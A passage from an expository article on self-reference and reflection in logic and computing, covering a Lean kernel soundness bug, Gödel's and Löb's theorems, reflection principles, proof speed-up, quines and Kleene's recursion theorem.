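# Self-Reference and Self-Inspection in Reasoning Systems: Whether They Are Needed, and What Incompleteness Allows

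## What self-reference, self-application and reflection mean

A deductive system is a set of axioms and inference rules that a person or machine uses to derive conclusions. Most such systems describe something other than themselves, such as numbers, sets or the behaviour of a circuit. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a system with enough arithmetic can also represent its own sentences and proofs, and so can serve as a theory about itself. Researchers have since built theorem provers and programming languages that use this ability. They disagree about whether a system that reasons about its own rules can do more than one that does not, and about how much such a system can establish about its own reliability.

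The question arises in practice with Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, meaning that it checks mathematical proofs step by step. A small component called the kernel does the checking, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof relies on the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about a simple rule for halving and tripling whole numbers. The proof had no visible gaps, but it was worthless because it exploited a bug in the kernel's handling of one class of data types, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the proposition from which everything follows, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour of his report. The release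 note from Lean (2026) acknowledges that a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick.

Lean's developers wrote much of Lean in Lean, and Lean (2026), a set of slides from June 2026, lists lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, among the independent alternatives to the standard one. To show that Lean's answers are reliable, someone could try to prove in Lean that such a kernel accepts only what the rules of Lean's logic permit. But a kernel that accepts False accepts everything, including a proof that the kernel has no bugs, so the result would do little to reassure someone who already doubted the kernel. A proof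 that the code follows the rules also would not show that the rules themselves are free of contradiction, a question Gödel's theorems bear on.

### A sentence, a program and a prover

In the strict sense, a sentence or program is self-referential if it describes or mentions itself. A sentence can do this without the word "this", as in the following example: "Forms a sentence of twenty-four words when it follows its own quotation" forms a sentence of twenty-four words when it follows its own quotation. The sentence is true, and it refers to itself by quoting a phrase and describing an operation on that phrase that produces the whole sentence. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* gives an English version of Gödel's own device, which is a little more elaborate and works by substitution. In arithmetic, a number that encodes the text is used in place of quotation marks.

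Self-application means running a procedure on itself or on its own code. Graham Priest, in Inference (2021), treats this as the essence of self-reference generally. It is often harmless. A program that counts words can count the words in its own source file, and nothing odd happens. The trouble starts with the assumption that some procedure gives the right answer about every program. Strachey (1965), in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, gave a very short proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a tester, Halts(R), which returns "true" if the routine R terminates and "false" if R runs for ever. Now write a routine called Contrary that does the following:

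1. Compute Halts(Contrary).
2. If the answer is "true", go back to step 1.
3. If the answer is "false", stop.

If Halts returns "true", Contrary loops forever, and if Halts returns "false", Contrary stops. The tester is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This is the halting problem, and the proof does not rule out testers that handle many programs and sometimes return "don't know". Strachey had heard a proof from Alan Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and had forgotten the details. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's paper of 1936–7. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many such credits and examines whether they are right.

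Self-inspection means that a system examines its own rules, proofs, states or behaviour, which it can do without a self-referring sentence. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) describes an example from HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Von Wright defined inside HOL what counts as a HOL proof, and in doing so found a few errors and obscurities in the system's logical core. The work led to no paradox, and it was useful much as any careful specification is.

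### Coding sentences and proofs as numbers

T stands for a theory, meaning a set of axioms and inference rules that a program can list and that is strong enough for elementary arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, successor ("plus one"), addition, multiplication and induction. The arithmetic requirement matters because none of the limits below apply to the theory of addition without multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that this theory proves or disproves every sentence in its own language, and that a program can decide which sentences it proves.

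T's sentences are only about numbers, so using T to reason about sentences requires a code that turns them into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes a code close to Gödel's. Each symbol has a number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the successor stroke "′" and 5 for "=". To code a string, we take the primes in order, one for each symbol, raise each prime to its symbol's number, and multiply the results. The string "0 = 0" has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so the string can be recovered from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the symbol numbers 1, 2 and the string "0′", the system's name for the number one. Any other scheme would work too, provided that a machine can both encode and decode.

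A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it has a code too. Operations on text then become operations on numbers. For instance, one arithmetical function takes the code of a sentence to the code of its negation. The most important relation is Prf(x, y), which holds when x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. A machine can test this for any two given numbers by decoding x and checking each step.

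Write ⌜P⌝ for the code of a sentence P. The provability predicate, □, comes from Prf by leaving the proof unspecified:

□P means: there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜P⌝).

We read □P as "P is provable", but it is an ordinary claim about whole numbers. A search through 0, 1, 2, … will eventually reach the code of a proof of P if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever without showing that no proof exists.

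### What T proves about provability

Let T ⊢ P stand for "T proves P". The German logician Martin Löb isolated three facts about □ in 1955, now known as the derivability conditions, which replaced a clumsier set from 1939 by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). T proves that if an implication and its premise are provable, so is its conclusion.
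- **D3.** T ⊢ □P → □□P. T proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable.

D1 holds because a proof of P has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number passes the test. D2 holds because one can join the two proofs and add one step. D3 requires the argument for D1 to be carried out as a proof inside T, which is laborious to check.

The list omits two plausible principles. The first is the converse of D1: if T ⊢ □P, then T ⊢ P. This holds when T is 1-consistent, meaning that every provable claim of the form "some number passes this mechanical test" is true. Consistency alone, the absence of a provable contradiction, does not guarantee it. The second, which looks the most harmless of all, is that □P → P is a theorem of T.

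### The diagonal lemma

Gödel needed a sentence of arithmetic that does what the twenty-four-word sentence does in English. The general result, which Rudolf Carnap appears to have been the first to find, in 1934, is the diagonal lemma: for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* rests on substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the function that takes the code m of a formula with free variable x, replaces x by the numeral for n, and returns the code of the result. A machine can compute this function, so T can represent it. Nothing prevents m and n from being the same number, in which case the formula receives its own code. Proceed as follows:

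1. Given A(x), form the new formula B(x), defined as A(sub(x, x)).
2. B(x) has a code. Call it k.
3. Let D be B(k), that is, A(sub(k, k)).
4. By definition, sub(k, k) is the code of what results from putting k for x in B(x). What results is B(k), which is D.
5. T can carry out this calculation, so T proves that sub(k, k) = ⌜D⌝, and therefore that D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

(If the language of T has no symbol for sub, a longer formula describing the function can replace it.) D contains the code of a shorter formula, B(x), and a recipe for computing a number from that code. It does not contain its own code, so there is no infinite regress.

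People often say that D "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this phrase. The lemma shows only that D and A(⌜D⌝) are provably equivalent, so they must have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning. The proofs below use only the equivalence.

### Gödel's two theorems

Apply the lemma to the formula "x is not provable". The result is a sentence G with

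T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proved G. Then T would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proved ¬G. By the equivalence, T would also prove □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. If T is 1-consistent, that claim is true, so G has a proof in T, and T proves both G and ¬G, which is impossible for a consistent theory. A 1-consistent T therefore proves neither G nor ¬G, which is the first incompleteness theorem. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser modified the sentence so that consistency alone is enough for both halves.

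From outside T, we can see that G is true if T is consistent, because G then has no proof in T and is equivalent to the claim that it has none. G can still be proved in other theories. If we add G to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves G in one line, though it has an unsettled sentence of its own.

The halting problem leads to the same conclusion. Suppose T proved only truths and could prove or refute every claim of the form "routine R terminates". Then a program could list the theorems of T until it reached either that claim or its negation, and this program would be the tester that Strachey's argument rules out. So if T proves only truths, there is some claim of this form that it can neither prove nor refute.

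The second incompleteness theorem concerns the consistency statement Con(T), which is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Its proof repeats inside T the argument that a proof of G would make T inconsistent.

1. T ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥). This is half of the equivalence for G, with ¬□G written out as "□G implies a contradiction".
2. T ⊢ □G → □(□G → ⊥), by D1 and then D2.
3. T ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), by D2 again.
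4. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
5. T ⊢ □G → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4.

The contrapositive of line 5 is that if T is consistent, G is not provable in T. Since T proves that G follows from G's unprovability, T ⊢ Con(T) → G. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, which a consistent T does not do, so no consistent T proves its own consistency statement. The theorem does not rule out proving Con(T) in another theory, or by an argument that mathematicians would find convincing on other grounds.

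The second theorem depends on the choice of □ in a way that the first does not. Rosser used a modified predicate, under which a proof of P counts only if no proof with a smaller code refutes P. If T is consistent, this predicate holds of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet T proves the "consistency statement" written with it, because the predicate fails one of the derivability conditions.

The reverse of line 5 is trivial, because a contradiction implies everything, G included. So T proves G ↔ Con(T), and Con(T) does not refer to itself. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a general version of this result in 1975. Their theorem covers any condition built from □ and the ordinary connectives, such as "not provable" or "if provable, then q", in which every mention of the sentence itself falls under a □. An algorithm produces a sentence that satisfies the condition without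 mentioning itself, and any other sentence that satisfies it is provably equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* says the theorem shows that self-reference "is not really necessary". The theorem gives that view real but limited support, because it covers only this narrow class of sentences and works within a logic whose central axiom is a form of Löb's theorem, which logicians usually prove with a diagonal sentence.

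### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence: a sentence K with T ⊢ K ↔ □K, equivalent to its own provability. Is K provable? No simple argument forces the answer either way. If K is provable it is true, and if it is unprovable it is false, and both seem stable. Löb settled the matter three years later by proving something more general:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

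For the proof, assume that T ⊢ □P → P. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then P". This gives a sentence L, and the argument runs:

1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ L → (□L → P), which is half of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)), by D1.
4. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → P), by D2.
5. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P), by D2 again.
6. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
7. T ⊢ □L → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
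8. T ⊢ □L → P, from line 7 and the assumption that T ⊢ □P → P.
9. T ⊢ L, from line 8 and the other half of line 1.
10. T ⊢ □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. T ⊢ P, from lines 8 and 10.

The proof uses the assumption only once, at line 8, to get from "P is provable" to "P". The earlier lines are routine steps about provability. Priest points out in Inference that the same steps with "true" in place of "provable" yield Curry's paradox, which can be used to prove any sentence.

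Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. T proves □K → K, which is half of the equivalence for K, so by the theorem T also proves K.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction, ⊥. The premise is then T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, which is Con(T), it follows that if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥.

Conversely, Löb's theorem can be derived from the second incompleteness theorem, and this derivation may make it feel less like a trick. Suppose T does not prove P. Then T + ¬P, the theory T with ¬P added as an axiom, is consistent. If T proved □P → P, then T + ¬P would prove that P has no proof in T. That amounts to proving that T + ¬P is consistent, which T + ¬P cannot do, by the second incompleteness theorem.

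The theorem is surprising because it shows a gap between what is true of T and what T proves. Suppose T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Then □P → P is true for every P. Yet T proves this conditional only for each P that it already proves, where the conditional adds nothing. If T does not prove P, it also does not prove that P would be true if T proved it.

### Truth, and two kinds of reflection

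Confidence in T cannot be expressed in T's own language by the sentence "everything T proves is true", because Alfred Tarski's theorem rules out the truth predicate it would need. If T is consistent, no formula Tr(x) satisfies T ⊢ Tr(⌜P⌝) ↔ P for every sentence P. To prove this, suppose some formula did. Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not true" gives a sentence M with T ⊢ M ↔ ¬Tr(⌜M⌝), a formal version of the liar ("this statement is false"). But by assumption T also proves Tr(⌜M⌝) ↔ M, so T is inconsistent. Gödel discovered that truth is undefinable in this way in 1930, before his incompleteness theorems, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory from within arithmetic. Arithmetic can define provability but not truth, so the two differ. If everything provable is true, then something true must be unprovable.

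With no single sentence available, logicians express trust in T one sentence at a time. The reflection schema is the list of axioms

□P → P, one for each sentence P.

Solomon Feferman introduced the term "reflection principle" in 1962 for assertions of this general sort, which express trust in a set of axioms. The instance with ⊥ for P is Con(T), so a consistent T does not prove the whole schema, and adding it makes T stronger. The reflection rule looks similar on the page:

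from T ⊢ □P, conclude P.

The schema lets an argument use "if P is provable, then P" as a premise before anyone knows whether P is provable, and by Löb's theorem this yields new theorems. The rule applies only once T has proved □P. If T is 1-consistent, P then already has a proof in T, so the rule can save the work of writing out that proof but cannot add a theorem.

The proviso about 1-consistency cannot be dropped. Harrison gives the standard example, which adds the false axiom ¬Con(S) to a consistent theory S. By the second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged theory is still consistent. But it proves that S proves a contradiction, and since it contains S, it also proves that it proves one itself. The reflection rule then yields the contradiction in one step, so adding the rule makes a consistent but false theory inconsistent.

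The rule has a further limitation, which matters to anyone who wants to build it into a machine and have the machine reason about the result. The □ in the rule refers to proofs in T without the rule. Suppose someone widened □ to also count proofs that use the rule, and it still satisfied D1, D2 and D3. Then T would prove □□P → □P for every P. That is the premise of Löb's theorem with □P in place of P, so T would prove □P, and the rule would give P, for every P. A system can therefore have the rule, but it cannot have a single provability predicate that satisfies all three conditions and also covers proofs that use the rule. Each time a formalised proof uses the rule, the next level up needs a new predicate.

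Harrison calls the schema and its relatives "logical reflection" because they strengthen the logic. He calls the use of the rule to shorten a prover's work "computational reflection". The word "reflection" has at least two other uses. In set theory, a reflection principle asserts, roughly, that whatever holds of the whole universe of sets already holds in some initial part of it. In programming language design, procedural reflection lets a running program examine and alter the interpreter that executes it.

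Advocates of reflection hold that a system that represents its own rules and reasons about them can prove more, or prove the same things in fewer steps. Others hold that self-referential constructions lead to paradoxes and that a system should exclude them, for instance by sorting its expressions into types or by separating the language being studied from the language used to study it. A third position is that self-inspection is harmless but unnecessary, and Harrison's survey of theorem provers comes closest to this view.

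## The case that reflection lets a system prove more, and in fewer steps

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T). But anyone who believes that T proves only truths should also believe that T is consistent, and so should accept Con(T) as a new axiom. Adding it gives a strictly stronger theory, and the same person has the same reason to accept that theory's own consistency statement. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether repeating this step often enough would settle every problem of a certain kind about whole numbers.

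The first stages are easy to write down:

T₀ = T, and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ).

If T is sound, every stage is sound, because a sound theory is consistent and so its consistency statement is true. The process can continue past the finite stages. Their axioms together form a theory T_ω, and adding Con(T_ω) gives T_ω₊₁. The subscripts are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2, …, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Every infinite increasing sequence of ordinals has a next ordinal after it.

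T_ω has infinitely many added axioms, so Con(T_ω) has to refer to them through a program that lists them. Two programs can list the same axioms even if T cannot prove that they do, and then T may not prove the two consistency statements equivalent. "Stage ω + 1" is therefore ambiguous until someone chooses a notation, meaning a program that lists the earlier stages. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that the properties of the infinite stages depend heavily on this choice.

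### Turing's theorem

Some statements have the form "all numbers pass this test", where a machine can apply the test to any given number. Fermat's Last Theorem is one, since a machine can check any proposed counterexample. Turing proved that for every true statement of this form, there is a notation for ω + 1 with which stage ω + 1 proves it. This seems to get around incompleteness by going one step past the finite stages.

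The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* is short. Let θ be the statement that every number passes the test. Write a program that takes a number n and does the following:

1. Apply the test to 0, 1, …, n.
2. If they all pass, return the ordinary notation for stage n.
3. If any fails, return a notation for the stage just after the limit of the sequence that this program lists.

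Step 3 mentions the program's own code, which is possible by a construction like that of the diagonal lemma. If θ is true, step 3 never runs, and the program lists the stages 0, 1, 2, … as it should. If θ were false, the program would, from some point on, return a stage that has the consistency of the limit theory as an axiom. But the limit theory contains every listed stage, so it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that if the limit theory is consistent, then θ is true. Stage ω + 1 has the consistency of the limit theory as an axiom, and therefore proves θ.

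But nobody has reason to trust this notation without knowing that step 3 never runs, which is the same as knowing θ. The proof also does not use the infinitely many consistency axioms, as Franzen (2003) points out in *Re: Progressions of theories*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. The same trick works at the first step if we describe the axioms of T as follows: "x is an axiom of T, or θ has a counterexample and x is the sentence 0 = 1." If θ is true, this describes exactly the axioms of T. The consistency statement written with this description implies θ, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom.

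Turing saw that his theorem fell short of what he had hoped for. He wanted to confine the non-mechanical part of mathematics to checking that particular notations really denote ordinals, and he had in mind large ordinals with simple descriptions. The theorem instead uses a small ordinal with a complicated and artificial description, and checking it is as hard as solving the original problem.

### Feferman's theorem

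Turing also considered adding the whole reflection schema, □P → P, at each stage, and wrongly conjectured that this would eventually yield every truth of arithmetic. Everything provable at any stage already follows from T together with the true statements of the form "all numbers pass this test". In each added axiom □P → P, □ refers to proofs at the previous stage. If that stage proves P, the axiom follows from P. If it does not, "no number codes a proof of P" is a true statement of the form "all numbers pass this test", and the axiom follows from that. But some truths of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" do not follow from T and the true statements of that first form, so no stage proves them.

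In 1962 Feferman used a stronger principle, uniform reflection:

for every x, if □φ(x) then φ(x), with one such axiom for each formula φ.

Here □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for x into φ. The "for every x" matters because a theory can prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on without proving that all numbers satisfy φ. For instance, a consistent T proves of each number separately that it does not code a proof of Gödel's sentence G. With uniform reflection, proving in T that every instance is provable is enough to establish the general statement.

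Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem at some stage of this progression, and that the stage can always lie below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes the main idea of his proof, which is to imitate the ω-rule by repeating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation. The ω-rule is an idealised rule of inference that concludes "all numbers satisfy φ" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …. Joseph Shoenfield had shown in 1959 that arithmetic with a computable version of this rule proves every arithmetical truth.

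His theorem has the same weakness as Turing's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a notation that leads to a proof of a sentence is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. Following a single path through the notations does not avoid this difficulty. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that some paths reach every arithmetical truth, but that identifying one is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths. It adds that Feferman stressed this point.

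In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) regard even the bound on the number of stages as a disappointment, because a fixed ceiling for all truths means that the number of stages needed to prove a truth can't measure its depth. They also show that if any computable notation is allowed, ω + 1 stages are always enough for a truth of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", and ωⁿ + 1 are enough for a truth with 2n + 1 such alternating quantifiers. These bounds are the best possible. With natural notations, however, the number of stages does track the strength of a theory.

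### Uniform reflection and induction up to ε₀

A single application of uniform reflection, with the ordinary list of axioms and no contrived notation, already gives a substantial gain. Kreisel and Lévy (1968), in *Reflection principles and their use for establishing the complexity of axiomatic systems*, showed that adding uniform reflection to Peano arithmetic has exactly the same effect as adding induction up to ε₀. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Induction up to ε₀ says that if a property holds at an ordinal whenever it holds at all smaller ones, then it holds at every ordinal below ε₀. (Arithmetic can state this because numbers can code these ordinals.)

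One half of the equivalence derives induction up to ε₀ from uniform reflection. Peano arithmetic proves induction up to ω, up to ω^ω, up to ω^(ω^ω), and up to every later member of this list, but it needs a separate and longer proof each time. It also proves that all these proofs exist, so uniform reflection gives induction up to every member of the list at once, which is induction up to ε₀. For the other half, one rewrites proofs in Peano arithmetic as infinite tree-shaped proofs whose heights are ordinals below ε₀, and shows by induction on the height that their conclusions are true.

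Reflection also helps prove theorems that do not mention proofs. Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow enormously, always come back down to zero. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove this theorem, but induction up to ε₀ can. Pakhomov and colleagues prove more generally that uniform reflection repeated along an ordering, with one further stage, proves induction along that ordering. They use Löb's theorem, so to show that Peano arithmetic proves this result, they need only show that it proves the result from the assumption that the result is provable in Peano arithmetic.

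### A sentence with only enormous proofs

Reflection can also shorten proofs of sentences that T already proves. The simplest example is a bounded version of Gödel's sentence. Let N be a huge number with a short description, such as 10¹⁰⁰. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H with

T ⊢ H ↔ "every proof of H in T has more than N symbols".

Assume that T is consistent. Then H is true. If H were false, T would have a proof of H with at most N symbols. A calculation in T would verify that proof and its length, so T would also prove ¬H and be inconsistent.

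T also proves H. There are only finitely many strings of at most N symbols, and a proof in T can go through them one at a time and verify that none is a proof of H. But since H is true, every proof of it in T has more than N symbols. With N = 10¹⁰⁰, that is far more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes a 1986 theorem of Pavel Pudlák, which implies that H has a shorter proof than the exhaustive search. Its length is at most some fixed power of N, which is still far too long to write out.

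With Con(T) as an axiom, the proof is short, because the argument that H is true can be carried out inside the theory:

1. Suppose ¬H. Then T has a proof of H with at most N symbols, so □H.
2. ¬H is a claim of the form "some number passes this test". T proves that any such claim is provable if it is true, so □¬H.
3. From □H and □¬H it follows that □⊥.
4. So ¬H implies □⊥, and therefore Con(T) implies H.
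5. Con(T) is an axiom, so H.

This proof refers to N only by its description. Even written out in binary, 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333 digits, and the rest of the proof does not grow with N.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked a version of the first part in Lean, measuring the size of a proof by its code number. Their bound uses a function whose value is 16 at 2 and 2²⁵⁶ at 3. They remark that, at an input of 10⁹, the theorem suggests that some provable sentences have no proof that a human could ever write down or read.

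The same gap occurs for sentences that do not refer to themselves. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, for some fixed ε > 0, every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least about n^ε symbols. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that once Con(T) is available, each of these statements can be proved by substituting n, and the length of the proof is proportional to the number of digits in n.

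Gödel had announced a result of this type in 1936, in a two-page paper without proof. He compared successive orders of arithmetic, where first-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about sets of numbers, and so on. He claimed that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of the lower theory has a proof of k steps in the higher theory but no proof of f(k) steps or fewer in the lower one. Other logicians proved the analogous claim for proofs measured in symbols, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim about steps. Buss also proved the stronger result that there is a family of sentences that the higher theory proves within one fixed number of steps, while no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them in the lower theory.

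### Where the gain comes from

The new theorems and shorter proofs come from adding an axiom, so these results do not quite establish that self-inspection gives a system power. Even without the axiom, T has the predicate □ and can prove a good deal about its own proofs without gaining a theorem. Con(T) is a sentence about whole numbers, which an outsider could supply. For uniform reflection, an outsider could even supply an equivalent principle, induction up to ε₀, which can be stated without reference to proofs.

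A theorem that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published in 1971 makes it harder still to credit self-inspection with the shorter proofs. Let A be any sentence that T does not prove. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of some length k in T + A but no proof of length f(k) or less in T. Saitou and Noguchi have checked this in Lean too. To see why it holds, suppose there were no such theorem for some f. For any sentence P, the theory T + A has a very short proof of "A or P", so f would limit the length of T's shortest proof of "A or P", if it has one. A program could then search all proofs up to that limit to find out whether T proves "A or P", which is equivalent to T + ¬A proving P. No program can do this for every P, because T + ¬A is consistent and contains arithmetic.

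The axiom A need not be true or be about T. If T is 1-consistent, the false sentence ¬Con(T) shortens proofs by as much as this theorem guarantees for any axiom. The argument also yields theorems of little interest, since each has A as one of its two halves.

Reflection gives a reason to accept Con(T) as an axiom. The trust that leads people to use T also supports Con(T), but gives them no grounds to add ¬Con(T). Franzen describes a theory reached by reflection as making explicit part of the mathematical knowledge we already implicitly have, provided we know that the notation for its stage is genuine. A program can also write down Con(T) from a description of T, and then do the same for each new stage, so nobody has to think of a new axiom each time. This seems to be the best argument that self-description contributes something of its own. However, a program fixed in advance to generate all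 the extensions lists a single theory, which has an unprovable consistency statement like any other. The reason for accepting Con(T) is also confidence in T, which does not come from T's own theorems.

### Speed-up without self-reference

George Boolos gave a striking example of speed-up in "A Curious Inference" (1987), and it involves neither coding nor a provability predicate. Write s(x) for the number after x. Three of his five premises define a fast-growing function f:

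- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, s(x)) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))

The other two are that 1 has a property D, and that whenever x has D, so does s(x). The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. The value f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

First-order logic can generalise about objects but not about their properties. It can derive the conclusion by going from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports Boolos's result that the shortest first-order proof without intermediate lemmas has on the order of f(5, 5) steps. The paper argues that lemmas would not help, because the lemma needed generalises over properties. Second-order logic can do this, and its proof is short. A number is defined as "reachable" if it has every property that 1 has and that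 always passes from x to s(x). Two nested inductions show that f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are, so f(5, 5) is reachable and has D. Finding such a proof also takes little human insight. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) supplied only some shorthand notation, and automated provers discovered the necessary lemmas and a short proof.

Harrison doubts that sentences like H arise in practical theorem proving, but there are less contrived examples of speed-up. One is Friedman's theorem that for some n, any sequence of n finite trees (branching diagrams) in which the k-th tree has at most k + 10 points contains a tree that fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but its shortest proof is at least as long as an exponential tower of a thousand 2s, while second-order arithmetic has a short proof.

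Speed-up can also occur where self-description is impossible. The theory of addition without multiplication is too weak to represent its own proofs. Pakhomov compares two ways of axiomatising it, one with induction and one that replaces induction with the axioms that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, … or k − 1 when divided by k. Both prove every true sentence in the language, but some proofs are doubly exponentially longer in the second.

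Extra strength does not always shorten proofs. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes results that Caldon and Ignjatović proved in 2005 about primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory that many logicians regard as capturing finite reasoning. Adding induction on claims of the form "some number passes this test" to it shortens some proofs more than exponentially. Some broader theories, which also reason about sets of numbers, do not shorten proofs significantly further.

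## What programs gain from access to their own source code

Strachey's routine Contrary calls Halts(Contrary), so it needs its own text as an input, and the program in Turing's proof about stage ω + 1 also mentions its own code. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved it in two lines, and discusses eighteen results in which it plays an important role. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, puts it in terms of programs. For every program Task that takes two inputs, there is a program R such that, for every input w,

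R(w) behaves like Task(text of R, w).

### A program that prints its own text

The simplest case is a Task that prints its first input, which makes R a program that prints itself. A single print instruction cannot do this by quoting the whole program, because the quoted text is only part of the program. The solution is the one used in the twenty-four-word sentence, which quotes a phrase and describes an operation on it. In the programming language Python, it goes as follows:

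1. Write a template for a two-line program, with a gap where a quotation will go. The template is `s = %r`, a line break, and `print(s %% s)`. Here `%r` marks the gap, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign when Python fills in the template.
2. Store the template under the name s, writing the line break as `\n`.
3. Add an instruction that fills the gap with a quotation of the template itself and prints the result.

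This gives the program in the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The program prints the quoted template after "s =", which reproduces the first line, then prints the rest of the template as the second line. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine.

The expression `s % s` is the program's whole text, and printing is only one thing to do with it. A longer program could count the characters or search for a proof about them, provided that the template includes the extra lines. Fenner's proof of the general theorem has the same structure:

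1. Let F be a program that takes the text of any program M and returns the text of this program: "On input w, run M on M's own text, call the result r, and run Task on r and w."
2. Let R be the program that F returns when M is F itself.
3. On input w, R therefore runs F on F's text. By step 2, the result r is the text of R.
4. R then runs Task on its own text and w, as the theorem requires.

Step 2 applies F to itself, much as the diagonal lemma puts the code of B(x) into B(x). Every step is mechanical, so programmers can leave the construction to a machine. In the University at Buffalo's *Supplement to Homer-Selman, Sections 3.6–3.7* (2004), the programmer writes a draft that uses a variable called mycode without giving it a value. A routine procedure then converts the draft into a program that starts by computing its own text, not the draft's, and storing it in mycode. Programmers can therefore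 write any program as if it already had access to its own text.

Fenner uses the theorem mostly to prove limits. For example, no program can turn every program into the shortest equivalent one. If one could, another program could list infinitely many shortest programs. A program R could then search this list for a program longer than R itself and run that program on R's own input. R would be equivalent to the program it found but shorter, so that program could not have been a shortest one.

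The theorem does not let programs compute anything new. A quine prints a fixed string, and a longer program could print the same string by storing all of it. Access to its own text helps a program mainly when something else depends on that text, such as the behaviour of another program that reads it.

### 3-Lisp

The recursion theorem gives a program access to its own source code, but not to the state of its run, such as the current values of its variables. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1982) presented 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp in which a running program can obtain a description of this state, change it, and continue from the changed state.

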